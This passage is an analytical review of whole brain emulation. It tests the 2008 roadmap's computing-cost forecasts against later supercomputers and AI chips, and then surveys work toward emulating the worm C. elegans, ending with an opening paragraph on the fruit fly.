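years earlier than human = tenfold time × log₁₀(human synapses ÷ animal synapses)

Emulating an animal with a tenth as many synapses as a human becomes affordable sooner than emulating a human. The gap is the time that affordable computing power takes to grow tenfold. Sandberg and Bostrom give this gap for four mammals, and the formula reproduces all four values to within rounding. Their values are in brackets.

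| Animal | Share of human synapses | Years earlier, 3.7-year trend | Years earlier, 6.4-year trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque | 14% | 3.2 (3.2) | 5.4 (5.4) |
| Cat | 3% | 5.6 (5.6) | 9.7 (9.7) |
| Rat | 0.26% | 9.6 (9.6) | 16.5 (16) |
| Mouse | 0.1% | 11.1 (11) | 19.1 (19) |

If the human brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, as the roadmap assumes, the 0.1% figure for the mouse implies a trillion synapses. Today's estimates are 200 to 300 billion. A fourfold error changes the date by only two to four years.

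For the honey bee, the offset is 51 years on the slow trend and 30 on the fast one. The roadmap gives the bee's number of neurons, 950,000, but not its number of synapses. Running the formula backwards gives the missing number. Dividing 51 by 6.36, or 30 by 3.7, gives about eight powers of ten, which implies about 10 million synapses, or ten per neuron. The same calculation for the sea slug *Aplysia*, with 20,000 neurons and offsets of 61 and 36 years, also gives about ten per neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom presumably used that ratio for invertebrates in general.

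The roadmap's synapse count for the bee is far too low. *Mapping the mind of a fly* (Pipkin, 2020) describes a map of part of the fruit fly's brain with over 25,000 neurons and 20 million synapses. That is twice the roadmap's figure for a whole bee, whose brain is many times larger. The complete fly brain has about 360 synapses per neuron. *Arthropod spatial cognition* puts a worker bee at about 810,000 neurons, and if they are as well connected as the fly's, the bee has about 290 million synapses. This reduces the bee's offset to 42 years on the commodity trend and 24 years on the supercomputer trend, which moves bee-scale electrophysiology from 2017 to 2026 on the first and from 2003 to 2009 on the second.

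Nobody has mapped a whole bee brain, so 290 million is a guess. The fly and worm figures are actual counts. The rule gives the following dates, using the roadmap's own 0.1% for the mouse.

| Animal | Synapses | Years earlier than human (fast / slow trend) | Spiking network | Electrophysiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 trillion | 11 / 19 | 2008 or 2023 | 2022 or 2049 |
| Fruit fly | 50 million | 27 / 46 | 1992 or 1996 | 2006 or 2022 |
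| Worm | 6,200 | 41 / 71 | 1978 or 1971 | 1992 or 1997 |

The first year in each pair comes from the supercomputer trend. The order reverses for the spiking worm, whose date is seven years earlier under the "cautious" trend than under the optimistic one. The slower trend assumes that computers also improved slowly in the past, so it spreads the dates further apart, with a later date for humans and an earlier one for worms.

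According to the rule, $1 million bought enough computing power to run the worm's nervous system with ion channels and compartments in the 1990s at the latest. More than 25 years later, researchers still have no emulation of the worm that reliably predicts its behaviour. The 1986 map lacks synapse strengths and cell properties, which a faster computer does not supply. The roadmap's dates estimate only when the hardware becomes affordable. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge this by calling them the earliest possible dates. They give no dates for their list of milestones, which runs from an animal with a fixed set of neurons, such as the worm, through an insect or snail that can learn, to small mammals, large mammals and humans.

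The rule is less reliable for small brains, even for estimating hardware alone. It leaves out the virtual body and its surroundings because, for a human, rendering a convincing world for all the senses takes several hundred teraFLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what the brain needs. A fly brain made of point neurons needs only about 2.5 teraFLOP/s. A fly's world would need much less computing power than a human's because it doesn't have to look convincing to a human, but simulating it could still take more than simulating the fly's brain.

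The assumption about synapses also matters more for small animals. In the electrophysiology row, the human brain has 10¹⁵ compartments and 10¹⁵ synapses, or one compartment per synapse. Scaling by synapses therefore gives a human neuron 10,000 compartments and a worm neuron about 20. That might be reasonable, since worm neurons have few branches, but it means the scaling also changes how detailed the model of each neuron is, when it appears to adjust only for size.

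### What the money bought

Enough time has passed to test the roadmap's supercomputer column, which predicted that 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (one exaFLOP/s) would be available in 2019. The stated price is $1 million, but the roadmap's arithmetic implies $100 million.

In May 2019 the US government ordered Frontier, a machine of more than 1.5 exaFLOP/s. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Exascale system expected to be world's most powerful computer* (2019) puts the contract at more than $600 million, including technology development, and gives 2021 as the expected delivery date. The first users got access later than that. ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government contracting, quotes the programme's director as promising some of them access in the summer of 2022 and full operation from January 2023. A second machine, El Capitan, also cost $600 million, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE’s NNSA signs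 $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* (2019). Its owners dedicated it in January 2025, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025). Route Fifty's *Energy orders up most powerful supercomputer* (2019) describes a third machine, Aurora, as a $500 million order for one exaFLOP/s, due in 2021.

TOP500 ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists 1.353 exaFLOP/s for Frontier, 1.809 for El Capitan and 1.012 for Aurora. Dividing speed by price gives 2 to 3 billion FLOP/s per dollar for all three. The next table compares two of these machines and today's AI chips with what the roadmap's two formulas predict for the same date.

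| Hardware | FLOP/s per dollar | Predicted by the 3.7-year trend | Predicted by the 6.4-year trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, mid-2022 (64-bit) | 2.3 × 10⁹ | 8.5 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁸ |
| El Capitan, January 2025 (64-bit) | 3.0 × 10⁹ | 4.0 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10⁹ |
| AI chips, end of 2025 (16-bit, peak) | 9 × 10¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10¹¹ | 2.3 × 10⁹ |

Frontier delivered about a fortieth of the computing power that the supercomputer trend predicts for its price, and El Capitan less than a hundredth. Both beat the commodity trend by a factor of two to four. The roadmap uses 2007 dollars, and converting the contract prices would raise the real machines' computing power per dollar by roughly a quarter, which changes little. Computing power per dollar grew tenfold every 6.0 years from Roadrunner to Frontier and every 6.7 years from Roadrunner to El Capitan, on either side of the "cautious" 6.4. If this pace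 continues, $1 million will buy an exaFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic around 2041, almost exactly the date in the commodity column.

The roadmap's appendix already shows why the 3.7-year trend failed. Sandberg and Bostrom applied that figure to computing power per dollar, but they took it from the TOP500 lists of 1993 to 2008, which contain no prices. The lists show how quickly the largest machines became faster, and one way to build a faster machine is to spend more. Roadrunner cost about $100 million, and its exascale successors cost five or six times as much.

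The trend no longer holds even for speed alone. Starting from Roadrunner, it predicts 75 exaFLOP/s for the fastest machine of 2026, but the actual leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, reaches 2.198 exaFLOP/s. LineShine kept first place in November 2026, on a list with only 27 new systems out of 500, the fewest since the ranking began, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Sandberg and Bostrom had warned that adding ever more processors could soon run into limits of energy, cooling and space, and LineShine draws 42 megawatts.

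Even these speeds probably overstate how fast the machines would run a brain model. TOP500 also runs a test called HPCG, in which the processors spend much of their time waiting for data, as they do in many scientific programs. El Capitan reaches 17.4 petaFLOP/s on HPCG and LineShine reaches 22, about 1% of their headline speeds. A simulation of scattered synapses may well perform more like HPCG than like the test used for the headline speeds.

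The figures for AI chips are more favourable, because these chips give up precision for speed. The research group Epoch AI estimates that buyers at the end of 2025 got 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second for each dollar. Bit-operations are the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in the format, so dividing by 16 gives about 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, $1 million buys 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, seven times what a time-based mouse model of point neurons needs. This is nearly forty times what the commodity trend predicts, but the supercomputer trend predicts eight or nine times more.

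This comparison favours the chips. Epoch AI counts the price of the chip or its module, not the server, and uses the peak speed on the data sheet, whereas the contracts for Frontier and El Capitan covered whole systems, and those systems' speeds are measured. Sixteen-bit numbers are also not precise enough for some neuron models. El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaFLOP/s, nine times its usual score, on a TOP500 test that allows lower precision for part of the work, so much of the chips' advantage comes from the shorter numbers.

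Performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, or tenfold every 5.8 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the same rate, with a 90% range of 36% to 66% a year, or tenfold every 4.5 to 7.5 years. A tenfold time of 6.4 years is well within that range, while 3.7 years is outside it. The rate is uncertain because it rests on only three years of data, especially as performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year when a new generation of chips arrived. If the average holds, $1 million will buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 16 bits in about 2032. The 5 × 10¹⁸ to 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s needed for a time-based human model of point neurons would cost $1 million between 2036 and 2042.

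Low-precision arithmetic moves the date for the same budget from 2041 to 2032, but the computing power that budget buys still takes about six years to grow tenfold. Forecasts that use it therefore start ahead of the roadmap's commodity line without assuming faster growth.

### Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

The 2008 tables treat each input as known and cover only the computer. Sandberg (2014) tried to fix both problems for the human brain in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. The model draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates when emulation would arrive, and repeats this 100,000 times to produce a spread of dates. In each run, emulation arrives when the last of three things is ready: affordable hardware, a technology for scanning a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model.

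The inputs are as follows.

| Input | How the model draws it |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | bell curve centred on the detailed side of electrophysiology, with a spread of about one level; the 2008 table then supplies the FLOP/s |
| Budget for the computer | $1 million to $1 billion, with every factor of ten equally likely |
| Computing power per dollar | S-shaped curves fitted to random resamples of historical data, so that growth eventually levels off |
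| Start of serious work on scanning | any time in the following 30 years, all equally likely |
| Scanning, from start to success | bell curve with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10, with negative values made positive |
| Neuroscience, from the same start | a much broader curve, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

The hardware part uses the 2008 method but replaces the fixed numbers with random ones. Sandberg credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the original idea of finding where the curve of computing power crosses the requirement. In the scanning part, work starts about 15 years after 2014 and takes about a decade, so success comes around 2040 on average. Sandberg considers a decade normal for a large engineering project such as the Human Genome Project. He has no comparable project for the neuroscience, and he argues that nobody will know what kind of problem it resembles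 until researchers have solved a good part of it.

Of the scenarios that ever produce an emulation, 2.4% do so before 2040, a quarter by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

That result covers only the scenarios in which an emulation eventually arrives. In the other 20%, computing power levels off too early. If these count as failures, the chance of an emulation by 2064 is 40%. The model also assumes that the scientific problem can be solved. If brains depend on something that no scan can capture, the true chance is lower, but Sandberg does not estimate by how much.

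Using an older dataset on past computers, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, moves the median date among successful scenarios five years earlier, to 2059. The forecast is still more pessimistic overall, because 51% of scenarios now never succeed and the chance of an emulation by 2059 is only about 25%. The bottleneck also changes: neuroscience is the last requirement to be met in 51% of the successful scenarios, and hardware in 32%. When Sandberg replaces the S-curves with plain exponential growth, which never levels off, the median moves to 2115. The exponential follows the slow average growth of the whole historical record, while the S-curves pick up the faster growth after 2000.

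Changing the shape of one curve therefore shifts the median by half a century. Given the record since 2008, 2115 looks too late. On the commodity trend, which has held up well, $32 million (the middle of Sandberg's range) would buy enough computing power for the roadmap's version of human electrophysiology in about 2059, and for the metabolome in about 2078.

The S-curve forecasts also have problems. Their median for 2100 is 7.7 × 10²⁰ MIPS (million instructions per second) per dollar, but the 90% range runs from about 10⁹ to 3 × 10⁴⁶, so data from the past few decades are evidently not enough to predict where growth will stop. Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for a kilogram of matter. At the top of the range, one dollar would have to buy at least 300 kilograms of computer running at that limit.

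There may also be a mistake in the units. Sandberg finds that an emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ MIPS, which he describes as roughly the proteome level. In the 2008 table, a proteome-level emulation needs 10²⁶ FLOP/s, or about 10²⁰ MIPS if one instruction does one operation. If he wrote MIPS instead of FLOP/s only in the text, the results are unaffected. If the program also used the wrong unit, it set the required computing power a million times too high, and the hardware dates are too late.

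Sandberg acknowledges that his model rests on little evidence. He calls it "merely a convolution of given prior distributions", and the priors are his own guesses. A reader who doubts the 30 years for neuroscience can change that number and rerun the model, which isn't possible with the 2008 tables.

If hardware is not the last requirement to be met, computers in the model keep improving while researchers wait for the science. By the time it arrives, $1 million may run a great many emulations at once. The number is below 1,000 in the densest part of Sandberg's results, but a long tail of scenarios reaches into the billions. Energy could limit that number, but the model leaves out its cost. Most scenarios need far more power per emulated brain than a living brain uses, and a few need more than the world's electricity production in 2010.

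For other species, whether hardware or neuroscience is the last bottleneck matters more than the median date. If it is hardware, Sandberg expects plenty of warning before human emulation, because researchers will emulate small animals first and then wait for computers that can run a human emulation. The roadmap's offsets of 11 or 19 years between mouse and human apply to that case. If neuroscience comes last, powerful enough computers for the worm, the fly and the mouse will have existed for years, and the gaps between species will depend on how long it takes to map and record each animal rather than on its synapse count. The 2014 model does not estimate that time for any species except humans.

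## How far has the emulation of the worm got?

Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986. Based on the trends in the 2008 roadmap, computers have been fast enough to emulate the worm since the 1990s at the latest. But BAAIWorm, probably the most advanced model so far, contains only 136 of the worm's 300 neurons and reproduces a single behaviour, a zigzag crawl towards food.

A real worm does much more. *C. elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and lives for roughly two weeks, crawls forwards and backwards and follows gradients of salt and temperature. When its food runs out, it searches nearby with sharp turns before moving farther away. It sleeps while it moults, and it learns to associate smells with food or harm.

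### The first maps and models

John White and colleagues, in the biologist Sydney Brenner's research group, published the connectome in 1986 after 15 years of work. Their computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, was too limited for the task, so they traced the neurons by hand through printed micrographs with coloured pens. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the cost at $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million for the whole animal.

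The map combined sections from five worms: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male. It also had gaps and errors. Twenty-five years later, Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, still found the published diagrams "neither accurate nor complete and self-consistent", and used new electron micrographs to improve them. In 2019, Cook and colleagues remapped both sexes and used the number of tissue sections a synapse spans as a rough measure of its strength.

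Neuroscientists now have about ten connectomes from individual worms, more than for any other species. Up to 40 or 50% of the synaptic connections differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age, although the neurons that touch each other are mostly the same. Nobody knows how much this variation matters for a model. Gap junctions are hard to see in the images, and many of the maps miss some.

Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a biophysical model of the worm's crawling in 1991. Teams in Oregon and Japan announced more ambitious models later that decade, but according to Asterisk, neither made much progress. The Virtual C. elegans project at Hiroshima University got further in 2004 and 2005. It simulated the circuits that control movement, and the virtual worm reacted to a poke on the head. The team knew which neurons connect but not their electrical properties, so they used machine learning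 to find values that produced the right reaction, which makes the reaction poor evidence that those values are correct.

Later models showed how easily a connectome can produce lifelike movement. Around 2014, Busbice used the worm's wiring to steer a Lego robot. *We Haven’t Uploaded Worms* (2014), a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, notes that Busbice had apparently set every connection to either +1 or −1. A group at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built a virtual worm from integrate-and-fire neurons, with connection strengths proportional to the number of synapses, and it reversed when it bumped into a wall. Integrate-and-fire neurons spike, but most of the worm's neurons don't appear to, so the model produced plausible behaviour using the wrong mechanism for most of its cells.

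### What the projects predicted

On 1 January 2010, the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a New Year's resolution to "simulate the whole C.Elegans brain (302 neurons)!" (The count in older sources is 302 instead of 300.) Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student in San Diego, saw the tweet, and by early 2011 the two had assembled a team for what became OpenWorm.

At about the same time, David Dalrymple started a project called Nemaload at MIT. He thought OpenWorm relied too much on anatomy from dead worms. He compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols erased and only the wires left. He planned to find the missing components with optogenetics, a technique that adds light-sensitive proteins to neurons so that experimenters can switch them on or off with light. An automated microscope would stimulate neurons in living worms thousands of times and record how the others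 responded.

Dalrymple expected to finish in two to three years and put numbers on his confidence. *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his forecasts. The table compares them with others from the same period. Kaufman's forecast comes from *Whole Brain Emulation: Looking At Progress On C. elgans* (2011), which reviewed the earlier projects.

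| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Idili, 2010 | would simulate the whole worm brain (resolution for 2010) | not met |
| Dalrymple, Nemaload | complete functional simulation by 8 June 2014: 76% | wrong |
| Dalrymple, Nemaload | the same by 1 January 2020: 99.8% | wrong |
| A commenter replying to Dalrymple | no whole brain emulation of the worm by 2015: 90% | right |
| Kaufman, 2011 | whole brain emulation is "probably hundreds of years" away | open |

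Dalrymple gave only a 0.16% chance that the worm would prove hard enough to take eight years. If 99.8% confidence is justified, only about one in 500 such forecasts should be wrong. He conceded at the time that he was probably committing the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take, but he didn't lower his numbers.

He left the project in 2012 and later wrote that $1 million in seed money would have saved it from cancellation. This matters for Kaufman's forecast too, because Kaufman judged how hard emulation is from a series of abandoned projects. A commenter on the 2021 post objected that small, poorly funded teams would have failed at many things that later turned out to be possible, such as landing a rocket on its tail. The objection is fair, because the abandoned projects show that "two to three years" was wrong but are only weak evidence for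 "hundreds".

### How OpenWorm's model works

OpenWorm had the broader aim of the two projects. Popular Science's *OpenWorm Is An Open-Source Virtual Worm, Accurate In Every Way* (2013) gives the project's goal as a digital worm that matches the real one in essentially every way, from molecules to behaviour. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes a modular design that makes it easy to change the model and add new data. By 2018 the project had more than 90 contributors in 16 countries and no central funding.

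The two main modules are c302, which models the neurons and muscle cells, and Sibernetic, which models the body. Users can run c302 at several levels of detail, from integrate-and-fire neurons to compartment models with ion channels. Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *OpenWorm*, explain how the two work together:

1. The modellers set the voltages of the neurons by hand.
2. c302 calculates the electrical activity of the muscle cells that receive input from these neurons, and from this the calcium concentration inside each muscle cell.
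3. Sibernetic converts the calcium signals into forces that contract the muscles.
4. It then works out how the body bends and moves. It represents the body and the surrounding liquid or gel as particles that push on one another, a method called smoothed particle hydrodynamics.
5. Other software compares the outline of the moving body with videos of real worms.

Signals passed only from c302 to Sibernetic, so when the simulated worm bent, hit an obstacle or reached food, nothing changed in its neurons. It had no sense of touch or of its own posture, and it couldn't steer by smell or temperature. Because the modellers chose the neurons' activity, a realistic crawl was mainly a test of the muscles and body.

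The OpenWorm team planned to add feedback from the skin to the sensory neurons. Their first goal was to reproduce the tap withdrawal response, in which a worm backs away when someone taps its dish. To do this, the simulated nervous system has to turn a sensation into a switch from forward to backward crawling. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still described the feedback as work in progress and credited OpenWorm only with basic locomotion.

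Missing data caused much of the delay. The standard way to measure an ion channel is patch clamping, which involves sealing a tiny glass electrode against the cell. Sarma and colleagues found patch-clamp data for only a small minority of the worm's channels. For the others, they had to build Hodgkin-Huxley models from measurements of related channels in other species. They wrote that anyone could already run the simulation, but its level of detail was "inadequate for biological research". Three years earlier, Larson had told CNN that the project was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to where it needed to be.

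*Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, a University of Washington thesis, describes another model, modWorm, which does include some feedback. The model combines the complete connectome with seven modules, one of which sends information about the body's posture back to the neurons. It crawls forwards and backwards when its neurons are stimulated or external forces act on it.

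### BAAIWorm

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, a simulated worm that uses cell shapes, synapse models and a 3D body from OpenWorm. The worm senses its surroundings, its neurons drive its muscles, and its movement changes what it senses next.

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model by Zhao and colleagues divides each of its 136 neurons into segments shorter than 2 micrometres and includes 14 types of ion channel. Zhao and colleagues checked five representative model neurons, including sensory neurons, motor neurons and two kinds of interneuron, against patch-clamp recordings. They derived the values for the other 131 by grouping neurons with similar functions. The connectome determines which cells connect, but an optimization program set the properties of the synapses to make the network's activity resemble recordings from real worms. The program was not constrained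 by which neurotransmitter each cell releases, so a synapse that inhibits in the animal might excite in the model.

The worm's simulated body consists of 3,341 tetrahedra and 96 muscles. Simplified fluid dynamics let the simulation run in real time at 30 frames per second.

Zhao and colleagues tested the model at three levels. Single neurons had to respond to current as the five recorded neurons did. For the network, they compared how correlated each pair of neurons' activity was in the model and in calcium imaging. The mean squared error was 0.076, so the model was typically off by about 0.28 per pair, which is not small on a scale from −1 to 1. If the real correlations were typically about 0.28 in size, a model that predicted zero correlation for every pair would do equally well. The model also seems to have been fitted to these correlations, in which case they are not an independent test.

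The simulated worm moved towards an attractive chemical in the zigzags typical of real worms. When Zhao and colleagues removed the neurons' branches, the synapses or the gap junctions, the network's activity broke down and the worm moved forward less well. This shows that the model depends on its wiring, as almost any network would. A more telling test would be to remove one neuron at a time and compare the results with living worms that lack the same neuron.

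Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, cite BAAIWorm as evidence that researchers have begun to simulate a whole worm brain, although imperfectly and for few behaviours. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classes it as a model of "a specific behavioral regime" and not of the complete nervous system. The second description is better, because BAAIWorm has 45% of the neurons, far short of the 90% or 95% required of a whole-brain model in the 2025 report and on its website. OpenWorm's older model has all the neurons and so meets that requirement, but it can't follow a smell.

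### Predicting activity from recordings alone

Building BAAIWorm required values for thousands of unmeasured properties. Simeon, Skuhersky and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training artificial neural networks to predict the worm's neural activity directly from recordings. Their networks contain no model of a synapse or an ion channel, so under the 2025 report's definitions they count as a simulation of the worm rather than an emulation.

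Researchers pooled calcium recordings of 284 worms from several laboratories. Some of the worms were moving freely, while others were immobilized, asleep or under optogenetic stimulation. The researchers converted the recordings to a common scale and a common time step of about 0.7 seconds. They trained each network on the first half of every recording to predict the next time step, then tested it on the second half.

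The best networks stay accurate for about 20 to 30 steps, or 14 to 21 seconds. This is harder than predicting one step, because the networks must base each new prediction on earlier ones. But the test is easier than one on a new worm, because the second half of a recording comes from the same worm as the first, so it doesn't show how well the networks would predict a worm they had never seen. The networks also receive no information about what the worm senses or does.

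Each doubling of the data divided the prediction error by about 1.57 for the type of network that improved fastest. From this, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting 180 steps, about two minutes, would require recordings of 8,400 worms.

To get their figure, they appear to assume that a network can predict nine times as far ahead if its error is nine times smaller. Reducing the error that much takes log 9 ÷ log 1.57, or about 4.9, doublings of the data, which means roughly 30 times as much. If the worm's activity is chaotic, the assumption is far too optimistic, because small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system and halving the error adds only a fixed number of steps to the prediction. If each halving added five steps, for example, an error nine times smaller would extend the prediction from 20 steps to only 36.

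Collecting the recordings would be feasible. In 2023, Atanas and colleagues recorded about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each. At that length, 8,400 worms would take 2,240 hours, or 280 eight-hour days on one microscope. Asterisk also proposes recording thousands of worms, then working out the strength of every synapse with symbolic regression, a machine-learning method that searches for equations that fit the data. But many different sets of strengths can produce the same activity, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings of undisturbed animals are often not enough to choose between them.

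### Why 300 neurons proved hard

A small nervous system is easier to map and run than a large one, but the worm is hard to model in several ways. Most of its neurons seem to send graded signals, which vary with the neuron's voltage, so errors in a model's voltage carry over to the next cell. Such errors often have no effect in a spiking neuron if they are small, because it sends the same pulse whether its voltage has just reached the threshold or gone well past it. Some of the worm's neurons do fire all-or-none pulses, based on calcium, but nobody has measured how often most of them do so in natural conditions.

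Researchers have measured the electrical properties of few worm neurons. Patch-clamping a neuron requires holding the worm still and cutting through its tough outer layer, and only a few cells can be recorded at a time. Fluorescent proteins that respond to voltage work in moving worms, but their signals are weak. In 2024, Tokunaga and colleagues used them to record individual neurons in several hundred worms, for 30 to 60 seconds each.

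Calcium imaging covers more cells. Atanas and colleagues recorded about 150 neurons in the head at once, half the nervous system, but only 1.7 times per second. The worm bends constantly, so software has to follow each neuron as it moves. Neurons were also hard to tell apart until researchers developed NeuroPAL, a set of coloured labels described in 2021. No one has yet recorded 90% of the worm's neurons at once.

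The neurons also communicate outside their synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors for them. In 2023, Beets and colleagues identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs; both peptides and receptors can have several partners. Neuropeptides drift through the fluid between cells, so a connectome doesn't show where they go. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that includes these molecules.

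Smaller signalling molecules can be just as important. In *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns*, Orenstein reports on an MIT study of how worms navigate by smell. To change direction, a worm stops, backs up in an arc and sets off again. The switch from reverse to forward depends on a neuron called RIM, which releases the neuromodulator tyramine. Worms without tyramine could no longer navigate properly, even though their sensory neurons could still detect the smell.

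An emulation must also be able to change the strengths of its connections, because a worm can learn that a certain temperature means food without growing new neurons. Kaufman suggested a test: train two groups of worms to respond to the same stimulus in opposite ways, scan them, and see whether the simulated worms differ as the living ones did. No one has attempted this with the models described here, which all combine data from many individuals to represent a generic worm.

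Combining data from different individuals can cause errors. A comment on the 2021 post cites a modelling study in which many copies of one simulated neuron had different, randomly chosen amounts of each ion channel. Averaging the channel amounts of copies that fired in the same pattern produced a neuron that did not fire that way. Cells can behave the same way with different combinations of channels, so the average of two working combinations may not work.

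These obstacles remain even with new hardware, such as the Intel neuromorphic chip used in *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026).

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

With Nemaload, Dalrymple planned to stimulate single neurons and record all the others. In 2021 he still couldn't find a publication that did both. Randi, Sharma and colleagues have since done so for most pairs of neurons in the worm's head, and published the results in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023).

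Researchers bred worms whose neurons respond to purple light, glow when active and carry NeuroPAL's coloured labels. Every 30 seconds, a laser activated one neuron for a fraction of a second while a microscope recorded the others. They recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each and measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of the 35,156 possible among the head's 188 neurons. The effect of neuron A on neuron B and that of B on A count as separate pairs.

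In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough for the researchers to call the pair "functionally connected". The signal could have travelled through other neurons. Many of the remaining pairs may or may not be connected, because they also failed a separate test for showing that a pair was not connected. About 11% of the functional connections were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate because inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active.

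The connectome partly predicted which neurons were functionally connected. Neurons directly joined by a synapse or gap junction were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons further apart in the network. But a large fraction of the directly joined pairs were functionally unconnected, and some pairs showed a large response where almost none was predicted.

Randi and colleagues built a model from the connectome, with connection strengths based on the synapses and signs (excitatory or inhibitory) estimated from gene expression. They stimulated each neuron in the model and compared the responses with those of the worms. The fit, measured by R², was below zero, so predicting the average response for every pair of neurons would have been more accurate. When a program chose the best strengths and signs without adding connections absent from the connectome, the fit improved but remained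 poor.

Signals outside the synapses account for part of the gap. The researchers repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release neuropeptides and some other neuromodulators. These worms had a smaller share of functional connections, and their responses matched the connectome somewhat better. The neuron RID, for example, has few and weak synapses onto other cells. In normal worms, activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that, based on the connectome, should barely have reacted. In the mutants, these responses were weak or absent.

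A search found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms but not in the mutants, only 4% of the functional connections. Signals between these pairs may travel entirely outside the synapses. They arrived about as fast as other signals, sometimes in less than a second, although neuroscientists usually think of neuropeptides as slow. The 4% is a minimum, since many other pairs may use both synapses and neuropeptides. But the mutants' responses also fitted the connectome poorly, so neuropeptides are unlikely to be the only reason for the mismatch. Errors in the model's equations and the animals' changing state probably contribute too.

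Synapse counts poorly predicted which neurons are active together in unstimulated worms. The model built from the connectome predicted this better, and a simulation built from the measured responses predicted it best.

The experiment used immobilized worms, and the added genes had made them sluggish. When free to move, they averaged 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, against 0.15 for normal worms. Their signals may also differ from those of healthy animals. The researchers stimulated only one neuron at a time, so the atlas doesn't show what happens when two inputs arrive together. They suggest that signalling by diffusion may suit a very small animal better than a large brain.

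Modellers can now test their simulations against an independent standard, the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) stimulates the neurons of a simulated circuit for forward and backward movement one by one and compares the results with the atlas. Toyoshima and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data*, run similar virtual experiments on a model fitted to recordings. One experiment activates the neuron AVE and tracks the effect on AVA, a connection that appears clearly in the atlas.

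### The proposal to measure everything in the same worm

The worm's connectomes, gene-expression profiles and activity recordings come from different animals. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2025), Boyden and Körding propose collecting all three from the same animal. Researchers would stimulate the neurons of a living worm and record the responses. They would then preserve the worm and map its wiring and molecules with expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its synapses. They would repeat this with many worms.

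The data would support two kinds of model. One treats each neuron as a unit with measured inputs and outputs and connects these units into a simulated nervous system. The other calculates how each cell should behave from the molecules in it. Measuring both the molecules and the responses of neurons in the same animal would let researchers learn how one determines the other. They could test the result by deleting an ion channel in the model and comparing it with a living worm edited to lack the same channel. This is a much harder test than reproducing crawling, because the model has to predict the effect of a change it was not fitted to.

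A single worm probably can't supply enough data. At the pace of the Princeton experiment, one stimulus every 30 seconds, activating each of the 300 neurons once would take two and a half hours. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a worm can tolerate a few hours of imaging in its lifetime. Since responses vary between trials, each neuron might need ten trials, or 25 hours. Researchers would have to divide the trials among many worms and combine the results, even though the worms' wiring differs.

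Reliable mapping results are also still hard to get, because the worm's outer layer keeps out many of the chemical labels that expansion microscopy needs. In 2021, Larson argued that the field needed its own version of the Allen Institute, because no single laboratory has all the necessary skills. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed a similar programme of stimulating every neuron and expected it to take thousands of hours of experiments, but they have not published a budget. Unlike Dalrymple in 2011, Boyden and Körding don't say when they expect the worm emulation to be finished.

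## How far has the emulation of the fruit fly got?

The fruit fly has nearly 500 times as many neurons as the worm, but in some ways it is easier to model. More of its neurons fire spikes, which suits simple threshold models. Researchers can also use optogenetics to switch on a single type of cell in a living fly and directly test predictions about it. A model of the fly's brain has correctly predicted the results of new experiments. But none of the models described here can make a simulated fly walk using only its own nervous system.

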